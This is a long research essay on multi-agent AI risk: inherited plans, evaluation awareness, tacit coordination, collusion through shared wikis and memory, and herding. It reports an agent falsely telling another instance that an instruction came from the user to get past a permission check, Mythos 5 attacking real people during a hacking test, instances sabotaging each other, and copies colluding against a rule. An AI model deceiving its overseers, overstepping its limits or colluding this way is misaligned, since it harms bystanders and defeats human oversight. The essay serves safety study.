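Newer models don't always do better on this measure. When Sonnet 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that it improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment but was slightly worse at resisting prefills. In the September audit, Mythos 5.1 ranked the same among the four models for prefill susceptibility as for misaligned behaviour in general, so the score may largely reflect how willing a model is to do harm with or without an inherited history. Running the same scenarios without the inserted turns would show how much the history adds.

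The audit also scores the model's cooperation with prompts that supposedly come from another AI instance and ask for help undermining a safety measure or copying the model's weights to an unauthorised server. The investigator plays the other instance. Anthropic acknowledges that this may not reproduce how several agents really interact, and that the audit covers very long tasks less well. Instances are most likely to inherit each other's plans in multi-agent work and very long tasks.

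Outside researchers can only partly fill this gap. Since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users insert an unfinished turn for the model to complete. Two of Wang and colleagues' three methods relied on unfinished turns, so most outsiders can't repeat those tests on newer Claude models.

### What a refusal can mean

An instance that refuses to continue a harmful plan in a test may object to the plan itself, may have noticed that someone else wrote the history, or may suspect that it is being tested. The refusal looks the same in each case, but a developer should expect different behaviour in real use. An instance that objects to the plan would probably also refuse to continue it from a copy. One that reacted to unfamiliar writing might continue, because a copy's writing would look like its own. One that suspected a test might continue once the situation seemed real.

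An instance can also refuse because of who is asking. During Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, one instance told a subordinate instance to post a code review. The subordinate refused because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. The first instance then started a new one and falsely told it that the instruction came from the user. An automated permission check blocked the command. The subordinate might have posted the review if the user had asked, so its refusal isn't evidence that it disliked the review. Anthropic found such attempts to get around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

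Continuing a plan is just as hard to interpret. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A developer who relied on its stated judgement would have expected it to stop. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

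A model that suspects a test may therefore refuse in order to look good, or carry on because it believes that nobody can get hurt. The effect can go either way, which makes it hard to correct for, and the problem is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema argues that the card gives almost no information on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

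The same uncertainty applies to the July incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could compare harmful and harmless plans in histories by the same author, the same plan in the model's own words and in another's, and the same transcript in more and less realistic settings. The second comparison is the hardest to make for harmful plans, because it requires misconduct that the tested model really produced. Anthropic's audit already includes some scenarios that continue real sessions in which a model acted destructively or recklessly. Such a session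 can serve as a control for the model that produced it, but a newer model would be continuing another model's history.

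## Can separate instances settle on the same plan without communicating?

An instance that inherits a transcript can see what its predecessor was doing, but instances working at the same time in separate conversations often can't see what the others are doing. A plan that needs two of them will then fail unless both happen to choose compatible actions. People sometimes coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students to each choose where and when they would try to find one another in New York City if they couldn't consult first. The online essay *Schelling Coordination via Agentic Loops* reports that their most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

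*Can Like Attract Like?* (2025), which examines how agents can gather in a network, credits Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* with popularising this problem. A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that separate parties choose because it stands out to each of them. The quality that makes it stand out is called salience. Noon works as a meeting time because each student thinks of it readily and can expect the others to do the same, even though it is no better for a meeting than 11:40.

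### The chance of a match

Suppose two copies of a model each choose from the same options, and each picks option t with probability pₜ. If they choose independently, both pick option t with probability pₜ², so the chance that they match is

Σₜ pₜ².

Suppose two copies of a model must each name a shared file without communicating. The model picks "notes" 60% of the time, "plan" 30% and "log" 10%. The chance that the copies match is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. They would match a third of the time if the model picked the three names equally often, and every time if it always picked the same one. The same formula, with two options, gives the agreement rate for yes-or-no verdicts.

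For two different models, the square becomes the product pₜqₜ, where qₜ is the other model's probability of picking option t. A model with the reverse preferences (10% "notes", 30% "plan", 60% "log") would match the first only 21% of the time, less often than if both chose at random. Two copies of one model can also match less often than chance if their contexts lead them to favour different options.

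*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a player who chooses at random among n options matches any partner with probability 1/n, and that no other strategy guarantees more. If the players are picking a number from 1 to 100, that probability is 1%. Two players can do better only if the names or positions of the options mean something to both.

### Models compared with people

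Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others had to match the answer of an unseen partner of the same kind, and the rest had to answer differently from their partner. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two independent answers were the same.

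| | No partner mentioned | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Among the 16 models, all now old, two copies of the same model matched more often without trying to than two people did when trying. Models from different developers also matched more often than people did, probably because they learned from much of the same text. When the researchers reran the experiment at each model's lowest and highest temperature settings, copies agreed more often at the lowest and less often at the highest, as the formula predicts.

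Multiple-choice questions exposed more weaknesses. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version participants picked an option, in another they guessed what a partner would pick, and in a third they tried to choose the same option as a partner. The researchers multiplied each match rate by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 on every question and perfect matching on a five-option question scores 5. The table gives average scores, pooling the answers of several Llama models and, separately, those of two Qwen models.

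| | Pick | Guess | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam: Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam: Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham: Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham: Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Within a family, the models did about as well as people or better, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions when Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers.

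The models did worst on questions where people relied on culture. When asked to match on one of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. People mostly chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The models tended to take whichever option came first, often assuming that another model would do the same. This failed because the researchers shuffled the options. Two copies given an identical prompt would see the same option first, so the rule would work perfectly. The test may therefore understate how well copies can match in a system that gives every instance the same instructions.

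Small changes to the prompt changed which Schelling points the models chose. When told to choose as someone from Nottingham would, they nearly always picked Saturday night. When advised to pick the option most unlike the others, they nearly always picked Ontario, the only one outside the United States. More reasoning didn't reliably help. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote elaborate justifications but still picked the first option.

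### Habit or reasoning about the other instance?

*Can LLMs Coordinate?* gave five reasoning models from different companies 75 prompts, ranging from "A number between 1 and 10" to "A surprising word". In reply to the objection about shared bias in this experiment, a reader who had looked through some of the models' written reasoning said the models clearly understood the task. But a model can reason about its partner at length and still give the answer it would have given anyway.

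Comparing answers with and without the instruction to match is a better test, because the instruction would change nothing if habit explained everything. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models told to match a partner chose what they expected the partner to find obvious. The number 1 made up 5.8% of answers when models simply had to name a positive number, and 78.8% when they had to match. The letter "e" was the fifth most popular letter without the instruction and made up about half of all answers with it, presumably because it is the most common letter in English.

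Much of the matching still comes from the answers copies give by default. Copies matched 58% of the time when they had no reason to, and telling them to match raised the rate by only 14 percentage points. People more than doubled their rate, from 14% to 31%. Aharon and colleagues' questions showed a similar contrast. People in Amsterdam went from 1.12 to 1.85 when they had to match, while the Llama models went from 2.02 to 2.24.

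The 14-point figure is flawed because the prompts that mentioned a partner also told models to think thoroughly, and the plain prompt didn't. Ballestero and colleagues checked this by adding a similar instruction to the plain prompt for the 14 models still available. Agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. The same models averaged about 73% when trying to match, so the goal of matching raised agreement by nearly 30 points when both kinds of prompt told models to think. On either comparison, habit alone would produce well over half of the matches.

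Trying to match can also lower the match rate, as it did for three of the 16 models. Claude 4 Sonnet's copies matched 89% of the time with no partner mentioned, but only 79% when they tried to match. Answers to the question about athletes suggest that this can happen when some instances abandon a shared default to guess what others will say. With no partner mentioned, 68% of all the models' answers were LeBron James. When the models had to match, he was still the most common answer, but his share fell to 37%. Two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would have matched at least 46% of the time before (0.68²) and at most 37% afterwards, because a match rate can't exceed the share of the most common answer.

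Models' written reasoning suggests a larger effect on their answers than it actually has. Another model read the reasoning and labelled the strategy in it. When models had to match, the share that considered what a partner would choose, or looked for a uniquely obvious answer, rose by 68 points, while actual agreement rose by 14 points. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, the models' reasoning often mentioned this, but agreement rose by only 1.7 points.

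What a developer can do about matching plans depends on why the copies match. If they match by habit, many of them can arrive at the same bad plan without intending to cooperate, and an instruction not to coordinate won't fully prevent it. Copies that were trying to differ still gave the same answer 27% of the time, even though they could think of other answers. When each model first listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Giving copies different personas also reduced agreement, so varying their contexts may work better than telling them to be different.

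### When two answers are equally obvious

Habit and reasoning are both less useful when the options are interchangeable. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees them a total of 5. She can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but they have never agreed what the light means.

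If Bob reads the light correctly with probability q, signalling earns an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) points, which beats the guaranteed 5 only when q is above 75%. Suppose both players are copies of a model that favours one meaning of the light with probability p. They pick the same meaning with probability p² + (1 − p)², which exceeds 75% only if p is above about 85%. A model with a weaker preference should therefore remove the wall and take the guaranteed 5 points.

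Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as meaning cat, so it did well with its own copies. When it played Alice with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the natural meaning was dog. Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also attempted nine coordination tasks with their own copies, and both failed often on seven.

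Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. A similar statement had little effect on the naming task, where most models already had strong favourites. In the light game, it seems to have made the models more confident that they shared a meaning without helping them agree on one.

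More capable models don't reliably solve this problem. Qwen3-14B removed the wall more than 95% of the time, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a much larger model from the same family, kept using the light. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When every player was given a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. Instances that share a developer's instructions may therefore coordinate through them, even if nobody wrote the instructions for that purpose.

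### One message and no agreed code

Instances can sometimes read text written by another instance but not reply to it. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested whether one copy of a model can use such text to point another towards a hidden choice. A sender received two words, one of them the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate copy read the words and descriptions and had to identify the target. The researchers ran each of 300 word pairs twice, swapping the target the second time, and counted a pair as a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and a receiver that always chose the same word would never succeed.

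Seven models scored between 69% and 100% when the sender had no restrictions. These scores are weak evidence of tacit coordination, because the sender could openly name the target and often did. Most models did much worse when their signals had to be inconspicuous. The receiver also knew there was a target to find. In a few informal trials where it didn't know this, Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination.

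Different models did worse together than copies of the same model. Under the stricter rules, three models took turns as sender and receiver for each other and succeeded on 40% to 83% of word pairs, compared with 100% for copies. The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers used only 30 word pairs, and they chose ones on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. This selection guaranteed the 100%, but copies might have failed on some of those pairs in a new run.

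### From a word to a plan

A plan with many steps gives two instances many chances to differ. If they match on each step with probability s, and the steps are independent, they match on all k steps with probability sᵏ. Copies matched 72% of the time in the naming task. At that rate, two instances would agree on every step of a five-step plan 19% of the time and of a ten-step plan 4% of the time. Steps can also depend on what each instance finds along the way, so instances with different contexts may choose different next steps.

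Some steps are also harder than naming a colour because both instances must be willing to act as well as make the same choice. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave two copies of a model a quiz in which each held answers that the other lacked. The prompt forbade sharing, but both could use a wiki that had no search function or list of pages. To pass on an answer, one copy had to post it, and the other had to look under exactly the same title and then use what it found. Five models did this in an average of 17% of the cases where it was possible. The titles weren't very hard to guess; about half of those chosen by Qwen3-8B repeated the wording of the question.

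The open web offers far more places to meet. Tan and colleagues describe an experiment by Schmotz and colleagues that gave agents web access but no assigned meeting place, then mapped where groups of two, three and ten agents met. To pass on information, agents need a meeting place that stands out to all of them and where they can write. Many famous pages don't allow this, but the few that do may stand out more as a result.

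The sᵏ calculation underestimates agreement when a single rule settles many steps. Aharon and colleagues also tested models on the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players separately decide who gets each of several discs on a board. If they agree on a disc, its new owner gains its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. With k discs there are 2ᵏ ways to agree completely, so two players who decided at random would agree on all of five discs only once in 32 games. But if both give each disc to the nearer player, they agree on every disc that isn't equally far from both. Against recorded human choices, gpt-oss-120b's results were close to those of a program that followed this rule.

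Instances might settle on the same harmful plan in a similar way. Suppose two copies face the same failing tests and are both trying to get all the remaining tests to pass. If both follow the rule "delete whatever fails", they would remove the same files without having to match on each one separately.

Hayler and colleagues tested longer plans by having models write complete programs for playing both roles in a game. They then paired a role from one program with the opposite role from a program written separately. Roles from the same program worked well together, but roles from separate programs did much worse, even when the same model had written both. In the game with the light, many programs used alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", so "off" would mean cat, but some models mistakenly put "on" first. Others reached "off means cat" by treating off and on as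 0 and 1. The order of the animals would also reverse in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Newer models have largely overcome this in more complicated games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to write programs that would cooperate with unseen partners in Overcooked V2, a cooking game. The models could run and revise their programs, but could test them only with copies of themselves. Six independent runs of each model produced programs for each of six kitchens. The table compares the programs' average scores over the six kitchens with those of agents trained conventionally by playing with copies of themselves.

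| | With its own other half | With an independent run |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional self-training | 171 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The conventionally trained agents had learned idiosyncratic habits that made them useless with an unfamiliar partner, whereas GPT-6 Astra's programs lost only about 5% of their score when paired with one. Programs written by different models also worked together. Memory of the game probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens. The two studies differ in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from letting them test and revise their work.

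Coordination may also be easier in the kitchens than in the game with the light. The kitchens' layout makes some divisions of labour better than others, and the players can watch each other and adjust. The programs took complementary roles, predicted how a partner would respond and sometimes formed conventions during play, so two of them can carry out a long task together without containing the same plan. The largest loss with an independent partner came in a kitchen where the players had to work out a convention during play. Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 there with a partner from the same run and 120 with one from an independent run, while Claude Fable 5.1's score fell only from 231 to 218.

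## What changes when many instances see each other's work?

Instances that can see each other's work no longer have to guess what the others will do. They can copy an idea, use a result or join a plan, and whatever one instance writes becomes part of the context in which others decide. Tan and colleagues also ran the two-copy quiz from the previous section with up to 128 copies of a model at once. They based the quiz's wiki on a public one that AI agents used as a message board in 2026.

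### The quiz game

The quiz has four questions, one per round. Each asks what share of workers in a certain US state have construction jobs. The right answers are random numbers, so no model could have learned them in training. Half the copies have private notes with the answers to questions 1 and 3, and the other half have private notes with the answers to questions 2 and 4. In each round, half the copies are therefore "holders", which have the answer, and the rest are "seekers", which don't.

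All the copies take each step of a round at the same time. First they can add text to one wiki page, then they can read one page, and finally they answer the question. As in the game for two, a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title, and pages don't show who wrote what. The rule against sharing answers also bans using anyone else's. The copies are told in the prompt that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but not that the other players are copies of the same model.

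Each seeker in each round counts as one chance to collude. If the seeker answers correctly after reading the value in another copy's note, the chance counts as a use, and

collusion rate = uses / chances.

In one game with four copies of Qwen3-8B, two seekers in each of four rounds had a chance to collude, for a total of eight chances. Seekers used a forbidden answer in two of them, so the collusion rate was 25%. Larger games have more chances to collude, so the share of games with any collusion, a simpler measure, would rise with game size even if no copy behaved differently. That share was already 99% for Qwen3-8B with 16 copies.

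The table shows the collusion rates for the five models that played at every group size. The last column is a prediction based on games with two copies.

| | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies | Predicted for 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% | 9% |
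| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% | 49% |

Most of the increase occurs because larger groups have more holders, and a seeker needs only one of them to have posted the answer on the single page it reads each round. Differences among the Qwen models come mainly from how often holders post. Qwen3-8B's holders posted in 86% to 90% of rounds, and Qwen3-32B's in 3% to 7%. When Qwen3-8B's seekers found an answer, they used it at least 98% of the time, despite the rule.

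### Predicting a large group from pairs

Let π be the chance that any one holder has posted the answer under the title that a particular seeker reads, and let h be the number of holders, which is half the number of copies. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them posted there is (1−π)ʰ. The seeker therefore finds the answer with probability 1 − (1−π)ʰ. Some seekers read popular titles and others read obscure ones, so the prediction averages this probability over all seekers and multiplies it by u, the share of found answers that seekers use:

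collusion rate = u × average of [1 − (1−π)ʰ]

Suppose seekers use 90% of the answers they find. Six in ten seekers read a popular title, where each holder has a 40% chance of posting. The other four in ten read an obscure title, where that chance is 2%.

| Copies | Holders | Popular title has the answer | Obscure title has the answer | Predicted collusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 2% | 22% |
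| 16 | 8 | 98% | 15% | 58% |
| 128 | 64 | nearly 100% | 73% | 80% |

With 16 copies, the popular title almost always has the answer, so adding more holders mostly helps the seekers who look in obscure places. This is also why the averaging is done last. Averaging π first would give every seeker the same 24.8% chance per holder and predict a collusion rate of 81% for 16 copies, which is far too high.

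Some models also post many made-up answers on the wiki. Qwen3-4B's seekers posted a guess in 86% of their writing turns, and with 16 copies they gave another copy's wrong number as their answer 22% of the times they had the chance. The full prediction therefore estimates how many right and wrong values a seeker will see, and assumes the seeker picks between them in proportion to how often each appears. Without the guesses, the prediction would be up to 34 percentage points too high for Qwen3-14B.

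The researchers estimated all these quantities from pairs, without fitting anything to the larger groups. Across 50 groups of 4 to 16 copies, the prediction differed from the measured rate by a median of about 1.3 points. But with 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, and with 64 or 128 copies the median error was 7 points. The formula assumes that a copy behaves the same in a large group as in a pair, but in a large group it may find dozens of notes on one page instead of notes from only one other copy.

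### How earlier notes become a precedent

Two copies in a pair choose the same title mostly because of the prompt and the weights. An option can also become more salient because others have visibly chosen it before. Tan and colleagues, following the philosopher David Lewis, call this precedent. They found one kind of precedent among Gemma's holders and another among Qwen3-8B's seekers.

The analysis of holders covers copies that first had an answer in round 2. These copies decided whether to post after reading a page in round 1 that showed what others had done. In games with 64 Gemma copies, they posted 38% of the time after a page with 16 to 31 notes and 68% of the time after a page with 32 to 63 notes.

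To test whether the notes caused this, the researchers registered their forecasts and then ran an experiment with pairs of Gemma copies. Before the first round, they gave each pair a page from a real 64-copy game, under the title the pair would usually read. That single page raised the posting rate in round 2 from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the 64-copy games. A page from a 32-copy game raised it to 42%, compared with 40% in those games.

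The researchers conclude that notes from other copies show Gemma's copies that posting is normal on this wiki. If the copies were instead posting to return the favour of a helpful answer, notes with the answer they had needed in round 1 should have had the largest effect. Those notes raised posting to 42%, but the same notes with an answer about another state raised it to 65%. The wording also mattered, since the needed answers didn't raise posting at all when they appeared as bare numbers.

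Qwen3-8B's seekers sometimes gave up on the wiki, guessing without reading anything, if they had earlier seen a page without notes. Among 100 pairs, 72 of the copies that held the answer in round 1 read a page with no note from the other copy, and 23 of these gave up when they later became seekers. None of the 28 that had seen another copy's note gave up. Large groups leave few pages without notes, so the share of seekers giving up fell from 23% in pairs to 1% with 128 copies. Correcting the prediction for this raises it from 75% to 86%, close to the measured 87%. But the researchers found the pattern after the prediction had failed, so the close fit isn't an independent test.

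Precedent can reduce posting, and it doesn't explain every gap between prediction and measurement. When Qwen3-8B's copies read planted answers to the first question, their posting rate fell from 80% to 59%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which played without the rule, met the registered criteria for precedent by 0.1 points, but its holders posted less in larger groups. The extra collusion came from its seekers, which favoured the value that the most notes agreed on. Only five of the study's 14 registered tests met all their criteria. The evidence that a crowded page changes behaviour is strong for Gemma and weaker for models in general.

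Models don't seem to be influenced more by notes in their own wording. In another experiment, Gemma, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120B each rewrote the same notes, and copies of all three read the rewritten versions. Gemma's wording generally had the largest effect on all of them. After accounting for each writer's overall influence, the readers responded slightly less to their own model's version than to the others. So we can explain why copies follow each other here without the preference for their own text that some earlier studies found in models.

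### Rules and capability

To find out how much the rule against sharing achieves, Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16 with and without it. Removing the rule increased collusion in eight models, reduced it in two and made no clear difference in four. The table shows seven of them. (The 62% for Qwen3-8B comes from a second run of the game that gave 58% above.)

| Collusion rate, 16 copies | With the rule | Without it |
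|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Both Claude models scored zero under the rule. Without it, copies of Opus 4.6 settled on one title and posted everything in their notes, so Opus 4.6 seems to have obeyed the rule. Sonnet 5.5 hardly used the wiki with or without the rule, so its zero is weak evidence that it follows rules. The two models that colluded more under the rule may have got the idea of sharing as a strategy from the ban itself, though the researchers didn't test this.

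The ban on sharing had more effect than the ban on using other copies' answers. When pairs of Opus 4.6 copies were banned only from sharing, no copy posted anything. When they were banned only from using each other's answers, holders posted 57% of the time, but seekers colluded in 5% of their opportunities.

More capable models did not collude more. With the rule, collusion tended to fall as scores rose on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but this trend depended on the four Claude models. There was no clear trend without the rule. Posting in the wiki and choosing an obvious title take little ability, so more capable models have no advantage there. The result may not hold for precedent, because the largest groups contained mostly small open models, and stronger models may learn more from the examples on a crowded page.

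### Telling copies about each other

The researchers also compared a prompt telling Gemma's copies that they were playing with other instances of the same agent with one that mentioned "copies of you" with the same weights and instructions. In groups of four, the second wording raised the collusion rate from 61% to 79%. The copies wrote on the same page under both wordings, but they were more willing to post under the second. A single word similarly changed how GPT-5.6 Sol treated other instances in Perrault and Wilder's simulation.

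In groups of 16 or more, the second wording made little difference. This had more to do with the stated size of the group than with a crowded page persuading the copies by itself. When the researchers told groups of four that there were 64 copies, the wording's effect on posting fell from 21 points to 5, although the page was as empty as before. It isn't clear why a copy would respond less to being told about 63 other copies of itself than about three.

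### Mixing models

If copies of a model pick the same title because it is the obvious choice, copies of different models should match less often. Qwen3-8B most often chose the state's name followed by "construction occupation share", which it used 51% of the time. Gemma never used that title and chose "Construction Employment Share" 76% of the time. Two Qwen3-8B copies picked the same title with probability 0.30, two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, and a Qwen3-8B copy and a Gemma copy with probability 0.054.

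If a share x of the group is Gemma, two random copies match with probability

(1−x)² × 0.30 + 2x(1−x) × 0.054 + x² × 0.64.

In an even mix, the match rate is 0.26, compared with an average of 0.47 for the two unmixed groups. A mixed group's match rate is below the weighted average by x(1−x) Σₜ (pₜ − qₜ)², where x is one model's share of the group and pₜ and qₜ are the two models' chances of choosing title t. A sum of squares can't be negative, so mixing can't raise the match rate above that average. The reduction is largest when the models have different favourites.

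Every mixed group that could be compared with unmixed groups of the same size also colluded less than the weighted average. But this doesn't show that adding a second model always reduces collusion.

| Group size | Qwen3-8B alone | Even mix | Gemma 3 27B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 30% | 52% |
| 8 | 49% | 45% | 62% |
| 16 | 58% | 60% | 73% |

In groups of four and eight, the even mix colluded less than either model alone, but in groups of 16 it colluded as much as Qwen3-8B alone. The copies of each model behaved much like a smaller, unmixed group. For example, in the even mix of eight, which had four copies of each model, Qwen3-8B's seekers colluded in 40% of chances, close to the 37% for four Qwen3-8B copies alone. Mixing offers less protection once each model has enough copies for them to find each other.

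### A shared store described as private

The copies in Tan and colleagues' study knew that other players could read the wiki. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use each other's work without being told that others existed. Four agents running the same model each received a short arithmetic task and a place to store intermediate results. The prompt described this storage as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

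Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one case, the first had to add up the digits of 659838 (39) and the second those of 861298 (34). Both then had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number, so they could succeed only if each saved its half in the store and found the other's. Agents could list the store's entries, which wasn't possible with Tan and colleagues' wiki, and the tasks supplied obvious names for the entries (C_A and C_B). No rule forbade sharing, so success here isn't collusion.

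Two researchers built separate versions of the experiment and ran 50 groups of GPT-6 Astra in each. Both agents got the right answer in 49 groups in one version and 47 in the other. When each agent instead had a private store with the same description as the shared one, no group succeeded. The agents also needed the ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, they read each other's entries in only 1 of 50 groups in each version. They all looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and didn't look again after their partner had written something.

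Other models failed at an earlier step. In the first version of the main experiment, the two agents with linked tasks saved nothing in all 100 groups of Gemini 3.7 Flash, and at least one of them saved something in only 9 of 50 groups of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models readily used entries when the researchers put the missing halves in the store beforehand. Gemini then solved all 50 problems and Sonnet 5 solved 48. As in the quiz, models differed mainly in whether they left anything for others to find. At least one agent in the group read another agent's entry in 493 of the 501 cases where a list showed one.

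These agents completed a joint plan but showed little sign of intending to cooperate. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their results just as often when the store was private. Only 21 of the 381 agents that read another's entry mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning, and none of GPT-6 Astra's did. The agents were apparently keeping notes and looking up a value that the task had named. A developer who searched their reasoning for an intention to collude would find none, even though information was passing between them.

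Agents can match each other's prices using public information alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no channel, they still used a public price list to match each other to the penny. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competing shops do it too. Prices held well above cost would be stronger evidence.

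### Following the majority

Precedent can also make groups of the same model disagree with each other. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, gave agents the titles of 48 new songs. Each agent chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents in some groups saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight such groups of 720 agents, and another eight in which the most recommended songs were also listed first.

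Random halves of a model's agents recommended nearly the same mix of songs when they couldn't see the counts, but separate groups of the same model settled on different favourites when they could. For all 13 models, when the list also put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who had seen no counts did. One group of agents may therefore agree strongly on a plan that another group of the same model would have rejected, because a few early choices went differently.

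The groups that saw counts moved further from the model's independent choices than people did in a similar experiment with music downloads. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs and the models only read lyrics. More capable models were less affected by the counts. In the quiz, by contrast, collusion had no clear relationship with capability once the rule was gone. One possible reason is that a capable model can judge lyrics for itself, but skill doesn't help it choose a wiki title, because no title is better than another until someone has used it.

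How often models conform also depends on who they are told is in the majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 16.4% when they were labeled as members of the same model family, and 6.9% when they were labeled as GPT models. The decrease with GPT labels was statistically significant. The increase with same-family labels was not (p = 0.09), but excluding one unusually conformist model made it significant.

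Even meaningless labels had an effect. Models assigned to a "blue" group followed a wrong "green" majority only 4.2% of the time. Asking models to reason first halved how often they followed unlabelled participants, to 6.7%, and removed most of the labels' effect. Models seem to discount answers from other groups more than they give extra weight to answers from their own, so hiding which model wrote a plan could remove some resistance to it.

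Instances that see each other's work don't always go along with it when it conflicts with their own instructions, even if they share the same weights. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The instances assumed that the others were obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work, locking accounts and killing competing programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

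### Does an instance that follows others endorse the plan?

An instance may follow others because their work has convinced it, or it may go along without changing its own assessment. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this difference inside four open models. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Each model answered first alone, then again after three scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

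The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal state, partway through its computation, into the words the model is closest to producing. They applied it as the model began its second answer and checked whether the top 100 words included the middle step of the right answer, here Spain. When Qwen3.5-4B had switched to the wrong answer, the right middle step appeared among those words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. The gap was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma 4 E4B and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The first three models were still computing part of the right answer after switching to the wrong one.

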